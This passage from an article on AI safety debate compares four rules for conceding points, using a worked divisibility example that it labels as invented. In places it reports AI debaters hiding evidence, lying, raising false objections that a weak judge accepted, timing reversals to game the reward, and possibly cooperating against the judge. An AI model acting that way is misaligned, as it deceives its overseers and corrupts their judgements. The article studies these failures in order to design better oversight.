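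Debate works better when the evidence comes in independent pieces. A piece's strength is the number of times it doubles the odds for its side. For example, Alice might have pieces worth 3, 2, 1 and 1, while Bob has two worth 2 each. The judge starts at even odds, and each debater has two turns. If both present their strongest pieces, the judge hears 5 for Alice and 4 for Bob and finishes at 2 to 1, or 67%. The full evidence is 7 against 4, which gives 89%. The whole error comes from the two pieces Alice had no turn to present. If debaters lead with their strongest evidence, the judge can also put an upper limit on the error, because no remaining piece is stronger than the last one that side presented.

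### Why binding claims could help

Debaters in this model can only reveal individual features. Kovařík and Carey think debate also needs broader claims, like those about the cat's eye in the 2018 proposal. A debater could then lose by contradicting its answer or an earlier commitment, even before the dispute narrows to something the judge can check. Kovařík and Carey expect this to favor honest debaters, because a true account of the world is consistent.

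In the bridge example, Alice could claim that all ten bolts are sound and challenge Bob to name a faulty one. The judge inspects the bolt he names, and if he names none, he has left her claim unanswered. One inspection can replace ten turns, provided that Bob cannot change which bolt he meant.

Kovařík and Carey argue for binding claims by pointing to what the simple model leaves out, but they did not prove that commitments help. They suggest modelling commitments as a network of linked claims, though they admit that such networks are hard to obtain and take a lot of computation to use.

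### Simulated inquirers

Gregor Betz's *Debate Dynamics* (2013) used simulations to test whether arguing brings people closer to the truth when there is no judge. Each simulated debater held a view on every sentence in a pool. When someone introduced a logically valid argument, any debater who accepted its premises but denied its conclusion had to change position. As arguments accumulated, the debaters tended to move closer to one another and to the truth.

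A calculation with invented figures shows why. Twenty sentences allow about a million combinations of true and false. A valid argument with two premises rules out every combination in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false, which is an eighth of the total. If 50 such arguments overlap only by chance, they leave about 1,300 combinations. The correct combination is always among them, because a valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. This narrowing works only if debaters give up positions that the arguments have ruled out, which is a reason to let them change their minds.

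Kevin Zollman, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), found that some stubbornness can help. His simulated scientists choose between two methods and learn from one another's results. If a new treatment works for 60% of patients and the old one for 50%, there is a 17% chance that the new one will help four or fewer of the first ten patients. If everyone sees this result and gives up on the new treatment, nobody will discover that it is better.

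In Zollman's simulations, scientists who began with strong opinions kept testing the less popular method longer, which helped well-connected groups. But when scientists with strong opinions communicated little, they stuck with their preferred methods for too long and the group did worse.

This supports delaying a concession until the evidence is in, but it doesn't support never conceding. It applies less to debates with assigned sides, because the rules already ensure that someone defends each answer.

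### When players lie to win

| Result | What the answer matches | Conceding and retracting | If a player lies or hides evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hunter | Everything the agents know between them | No such moves | The guarantee fails |
| Parsons and colleagues | Not always their joint knowledge, even if they are honest | Agents must accept a claim they cannot defeat, and cannot retract | The agents no longer follow the rules the proofs assume |
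| Prakken | The arguments put forward and what follows from them | The theorem excludes both | The guarantee holds, but the arguments may be false |
| Kovařík and Carey | The truth, if there are enough turns | No such moves | It survives hidden evidence, and lies that the opponent can expose and the judge can check |

Black and Hunter's guarantee can fail if an agent leaves out a single fact. If the patient's agent wanted a mammogram and did not mention the pregnancy, the surgeon's agent could not build the argument against the procedure, and the dialogue would end in favor of the mammogram. A zero-sum reward gives debaters a reason to hide facts that would help their opponent.

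Prakken's result holds up better because one of its two conditions is that players make every available counterargument, and a player who is behind wants to do that. But the result concerns only how the arguments relate to one another. If Alice invents the computer that assigned the patients, and then invents a plan when Bob asks how she knows, her claim can stand under Dung's rule even if it is false. Prakken's other condition, that nobody concedes or retracts, offers some support for a ban on conceding. None of these proofs shows that allowing concessions helps the right side win.

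Kovařík and Carey's result comes closest to what AI debate needs, because it concerns the truth and assumes that both debaters are trying to win. They leave out lies about individual features because an opponent could point out the lie, and the judge could check it and penalise the liar. Lies about broader claims are harder to catch, because the debaters first have to narrow the dispute to something the judge can check, and an obfuscated argument prevents that.

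## Four concession rules compared on one debate

Without experiments that compare concession rules directly, a worked example can at least show which moves each rule would reward. The comparison below is an original analysis with invented figures, so it is not evidence of how real models would behave under these rules.

Someone asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 4 or by 6. Alice answers 416 in three steps, and Bob objects to each one.

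| Alice's step | Bob's objection | Valid? | Chance the judge upholds it (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 of the numbers are divisible by 4 | *Range*: it is 249, because 1,000 does not count | No | 10% |
| 166 are divisible by 6 | *Rounding*: 1,000 ÷ 6 is 166.7, which rounds to 167 | No | 30% |
| So 250 + 166 = 416 are divisible by 4 or 6 | *Double counting*: 12, 24 and so on appear in both groups | Yes | 80% |

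Alice counted the 83 multiples of 12 twice, so the correct answer is 333. Bob's other objections are wrong, because the range includes 1,000 and the 167th multiple of 6 is 1,002. The judge is too weak to be sure about any of this. The last column gives s, the chance that the judge sides with Bob after both debaters have argued the point.

### The protocols

Under every rule, Alice posts numbered steps and Bob posts his objections. Her solution fails if she has conceded an objection to any of its steps or if the judge upholds one.

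1. *No concession.* Alice must argue against every objection, and Bob may not drop any. The judge rules on all of them.
2. *Free concession.* Either debater may accept a point or take back a statement at any time, without giving a reason. Nobody keeps a list of commitments. The judge rules on whatever the debaters still dispute in their last turns.
3. *Priced concession.* Alice must concede or challenge each objection, and a public record shows her choice. If she concedes, k points move from her to Bob. If she challenges, the judge rules on that objection alone. L points move to Bob if the judge upholds it, and F points move to Alice if the judge rejects it. A debater who reverses a recorded position pays a fee of r points, unless the debater gives a reason that is not yet on the record. Withdrawn entries stay visible.
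4. *Scored probabilities.* On every turn, both debaters state at the same time how likely each step is to be correct. They may change their figures freely, and the record keeps all of them. At the end, the judge decides one step chosen at random, and the debater whose figures were more accurate gains points from the other.

The last two rules depend on numbered steps, which may themselves reduce accuracy. Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic and had it write short numbered steps. Its accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format diverted effort from the mathematics.

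### What happens without a price

Suppose that under the first two rules Alice earns one point if her solution survives, and Bob earns it if the solution fails.

With no concession, the judge has three chances to reject the solution. If the rulings are independent, the solution fails 87% of the time, as it should, but the judge gets all three rulings right only half the time. The same rule would also often reject a correct solution. If all three steps were true, and the judge upheld Bob's last objection only 30% of the time, the solution would survive just 44% of debates. Bob isn't penalized for a bad objection, so he benefits from raising as many as he can.

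With free concession, an honest Alice accepts the double-counting objection and might correct her answer to 333. The judge then has only two objections to rule on, and gets both right 63% of the time.

Although the rule sets no penalty for conceding, Alice is certain to lose the point if she concedes. Arguing against all three objections would give her a 13% chance of keeping it, so training would teach her to argue rather than concede.

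In the experiment closest to this rule, Elasky and colleagues let an untrained critic choose whether to agree. Judges did just as well with only the solution and the critic's opening speech as when the debaters also rebutted each other. The study did not compare letting the critic choose with any other rule.

### Setting the price of a concession

Suppose for now that the transfers under priced concession are the debaters' whole reward. If Alice challenges an objection, she loses L with probability s and gains F otherwise. Her average loss is

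sL − (1 − s)F.

Conceding costs her k, so she does better to concede when k is smaller than this, which means when

s > (k + F) ÷ (L + F).

The table shows her best choices with L = 0.5 and F = 0.1.

| Price k | Alice concedes if s is above | Double counting (80%) | Rounding (30%) | Range (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/6 | Concede | Concede | Challenge |
| 0.2 | 1/2 | Concede | Challenge | Challenge |
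| 0.5 | 1 | Challenge | Challenge | Challenge |

When conceding carries no penalty, Alice concedes far too much. If she challenges an objection, Bob's average gain equals her average loss, so he gains on average only when s is above 1/6, and she concedes in exactly those cases. When the penalty for conceding equals the penalty for losing, she never concedes, because a challenge at least gives her a chance of winning.

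If conceding carries a penalty of 0.2, the debater concedes when the judge is more likely than not to uphold the objection. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to interpret concessions this way but doubted that the interpretation was correct. The penalty gives debaters a reason to concede only in such cases, which would make the interpretation correct. For other stakes, the required penalty is k = (L − F)/2.

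Alice now loses 0.2 by conceding the double counting, instead of an average of 0.38 by contesting it. She challenges the rounding objection and loses 0.08 on average. Bob would lose 0.04 on average by raising the range objection, so he should leave it out.

The forfeit F would also discourage the nitpicking that the DeepMind critic learned, because an objection with a one-in-eight chance of succeeding would lose Bob 0.025 on average.

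Bob can still gain from raising the rounding objection, although it is false. F would have to be above 0.21 to prevent this. If developers raised F to 0.3, they would have to lower the penalty for conceding to 0.1 to keep the threshold at one half, and Bob would gain half as much from a valid objection that Alice conceded. If F were as large as L, he would gain nothing from such an objection and have no reason to raise it.

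Bob could also collect the penalty for corrections that do not matter. Suppose Alice remarked in passing that every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 4, which is false but plays no part in her solution. She would concede Bob's objection and lose 0.2. A commenter on the rules of Barnes and colleagues expected a debater caught in a lie to argue that the point was irrelevant, and thought a lot would depend on how much judges rewarded correct objections to irrelevant points. Developers could set lower stakes for objections that leave the answer unchanged, but somebody would have to decide which objections qualify.

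### Why the price is a transfer

Developers could instead reward concessions with extra points that the other debater does not lose. Kovařík (2020), in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, warned against such changes. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater would speak up if confusion meant a draw, but would do better to stay silent if it meant that both debaters lost. He also feared that such changes would lead debaters to ignore each other's mistakes, as Demski's scoring could.

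By contrast, the more recent *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical study of learning from debates, found that debate can work better when the debaters cooperate than when they are opponents. This is a reason to study cooperative formats, but it does not resolve Kovařík's worry about debaters who cooperate to the judge's detriment. Transfers are the safer choice if developers do not trust the debaters.

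Demski noted in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that debaters who concede as early as they should produce short debates, which leave fewer training examples of how to answer a dishonest objection. With priced concession, the judge would rarely rule on strong objections, so the debaters' estimates of s could go out of date. Developers could send a random sample of conceded objections to the judge anyway, without moving any points.

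### When the final verdict also counts

The price formula assumes that both debaters know s and care only about their average score, and that the stakes on different points add together.

Models may not know s. In the policy debates described earlier, debaters were far too confident of winning. If Alice thinks every objection is 30 percentage points less likely to succeed than it really is, a price of 0.2 will make her concede only when s is above 80%. A risk-averse debater would instead concede some objections that she would probably have defeated.

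The assumption about adding up is the most doubtful in propose-critique debates, because one fatal objection can sink the whole solution. Suppose Alice also earns V points if her solution survives, and only the double-counting objection is left. Conceding now costs her k + V. A challenge costs her s(L + V) − (1 − s)F on average, so she concedes when

s > (k + V + F) ÷ (L + V + F).

If V is 1 and the other figures stay the same, the threshold rises from 50% to 81%, so Alice would fight the double-counting objection even though the judge has an 80% chance of upholding it.

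To bring the threshold back to one half, k would have to be −0.3, which means Bob would have to give Alice 0.3 points for conceding. He would still gain overall, because her concession also wins him the point for the verdict.

This fits Ethan Elasky's point, in a 2026 comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, that debaters need a reward for conceding in propose-critique debate. He did not say how large the reward should be, but the formula suggests that it has to grow with the value of the verdict and that a prompt inviting debaters to concede would not be a substitute for it.

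Bob also needs a reason to accept a correct solution. Under priced concession, all he gains by accepting a step is avoiding the forfeit he would risk by objecting, so he has a reason to accept it only when his best objection has less than a one-in-six chance of succeeding.

### When a reversal pays

The critic that learned to agree with solutions and then attack them gained from its timing. With the figures used earlier, Bob's false objection succeeds 20% of the time if Alice can answer it and 50% if she cannot, so it is worth 0.02 points to him early and 0.2 late. If he first agrees with the step and then attacks it, he gains 0.18 from the delay, so any fee above 0.18 would stop him. If the objection is worth raising early at all, and Alice would challenge it, the fee has to exceed

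(late s − early s) × (L + F).

Priced concession also gives Bob a reason to delay valid objections. If he raises double counting early, Alice concedes and he earns 0.2, but if he waits until she can no longer concede, he earns 0.38 on average. Alice therefore needs the right to concede any objection, including one from Bob's last turn. If she has that right, no late objection can earn him more than 0.2, and a fee of 0.2 is enough to ensure that he never gains by reversing.

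The penalty for reversing a position does not stop the debater from staying silent about a step until the end, because he has not reversed anything. Preventing this requires a separate rule against late arguments.

Alice can abuse timing as well. Suppose she concedes the double-counting objection, Bob moves on, and she takes the concession back in her last turn. Bob can no longer explain the mistake, so s has fallen to 30%. She recovers the 0.2 she paid and loses 0.08 on average from the judge's ruling, a gain of 0.12. With s now standing for the lower chance, the gain is

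k + F − s(L + F).

This can never exceed k + F, which is 0.3 here. A fee of 0.3 would therefore stop reversals by either debater that rely only on timing.

The fee does not apply when a debater gives a new reason, because honest corrections should not be penalized. If Alice conceded the rounding objection and then listed the multiples of 6, she could show that the last one in range is 166 × 6 = 996 and withdraw her concession without the fee. The judge would only have to check that this reason was not already on the record, which is easier than deciding whether it was right.

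But language models can easily produce new bad reasons. If a new but false argument lowered s to 30%, Alice would gain the same 0.12 and avoid the fee. So Bob needs a turn to answer each new reason before the judge rules.

### Scoring probabilities

Under the last rule, Alice does not have to choose between conceding and challenging. Suppose she gives a step probability a and Bob gives it probability b. Let v be 1 if the judge accepts the step and 0 if not. Alice receives

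(b − v)² − (a − v)²,

and Bob receives the same amount with the opposite sign. If the judge accepts the step with probability p, Alice's average reward is

(b − p)² − (a − p)².

She does best by stating p, whatever Bob says. In the example, both debaters should give the three steps 90%, 70% and 20%. The record then shows that the third step is doubtful and that the second is less secure than the first. A list of concessions would not show the difference between the first two.

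Changing one's mind carries no penalty beyond the earlier error. If Alice began at 90% on the third step and now thinks the judge has only a 20% chance of accepting it, moving to 20% lowers her expected squared error from 0.65 to 0.16, so she has no reason to keep defending 90%.

If only the final figures counted, each debater could wait and copy the other. Averaging the score over all turns prevents this. If Bob moves to 20% one turn before Alice does, he gains 0.49 on average for that turn, so he has a reason to look for the flaw and report it promptly.

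When a debater gives a separate probability for each step, the judge may miss what the debater knows about the steps together. Suppose Bob is sure that 416 is wrong because of an error in either the second or the third step, but he doesn't know which. If he gives each step a 50% chance of being correct, the judge may multiply the two and conclude that the solution has a 25% chance of being right. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by having debaters condition each answer on earlier ones. Bob would then give the second step a 50% chance, and the third a 0% chance if the second is correct.

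The scoring does not reward Alice for solving the problem. She could post a wrong solution, forecast accurately that the judge would reject it, and lose nothing. Developers would have to add a reward for solutions the judge accepts. That reward would give her a reason to inflate her forecasts if the judge could see them, so the judge should decide before reading them.

A sound scoring rule may also fail to teach anything, as Guan and Hou found when they trained models for prover-estimator debate.

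### Four difficult cases

The table compares the rules when a debater or the judge behaves badly. It assumes k = 0.2 and no separate reward for the verdict under priced concession. Points under the last two rules are on different scales.

| Rule | Pliant debater | Stubborn debater | Liar | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concession | Has to defend true steps | Loses nothing extra | Follows the same rules as an honest debater | May get any ruling wrong |
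| Free concession | Gives up true steps | Loses nothing extra | Can agree and then reverse | May get any disputed point wrong |
| Priced concession | Overpays by 0.12 for conceding the rounding objection | Overpays by 0.18 for fighting double counting | Gains if a lie brings s below one half | Can make both debaters accept a falsehood |
| Scored probabilities | Loses 0.16 by giving a 70% step 30% | Loses 0.62 by giving a 20% step 99% | Gains if the opponent does not foresee the lie's effect | Leads debaters to give true steps low figures |

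The losses for pliant and stubborn debaters matter only if the debaters are trained on them. An untrained model that gives in to pressure would probably continue to, since describing imaginary payoffs in a prompt did not make panel members keep more of their right answers. A former debating champion, commenting on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, wrote that AI debaters tend to be too eager to agree, but worried that training them to be aggressive could give them bad habits elsewhere. A penalty for conceding is a narrower remedy, because it applies only when the debater could have expected to do better by arguing.

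How well the penalty works against a liar depends on the judge. Suppose Alice knows that she has counted some numbers twice, but claims that the question asks for each divisor separately. If this lowers s from 80% to 40%, she loses 0.14 on average from a challenge, which is less than the 0.2 she would lose by conceding honestly.

Kenton and colleagues tested debaters told to mislead. When they instructed Alice to write convincing wrong solutions, she stopped following the instruction during training and reached about her usual accuracy, apparently because correct solutions were an easier way to win. They instructed Bob to bring about wrong verdicts and gave him a weakened judge. At first he often missed obvious errors or conceded to plainly flawed mathematics. Later he claimed arithmetic mistakes that did not exist, and training did not correct this because the judge believed him. Alice's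 accuracy improved anyway. The experiment had no forfeit for false objections, but one would have helped little because the judge upheld them.

A biased judge is the most serious problem for priced concession. Suppose confident critics impress the judge, so that the rounding objection has a 70% chance of being upheld instead of 30%. With no concession, the judge wrongly upholds it in 70% of debates. With priced concession, Alice concedes it every time, so the mistake becomes certain and both debaters agree on the record that 167 numbers are divisible by 6. With scored probabilities, both debaters give the true step a probability of 30%, which is misleading but still shows that the step is in doubt.

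This happens because s is the chance that the judge will uphold an objection, not the chance that the objection is true. Every threshold and fee above gives debaters a reason to predict the judge. This is more concerning because *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* found that a slightly unreliable judge can make learning from debate disproportionately less accurate.

Developers can correct for some biases by changing the price, which they could set by testing the judge on questions with known answers. If the judge upheld valid objections at least 90% of the time and invalid ones at most 70% of the time, a threshold of 80% would separate them, and the price would be 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.38. Changing the price can't help if the judge upholds invalid objections as often as valid ones.

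The judge can also check whether a concession is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate improved judges' scores by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge verified the critic's claims. By the same reasoning, a judge who saw Alice concede the rounding objection should still check the objection by multiplying 167 by 6.
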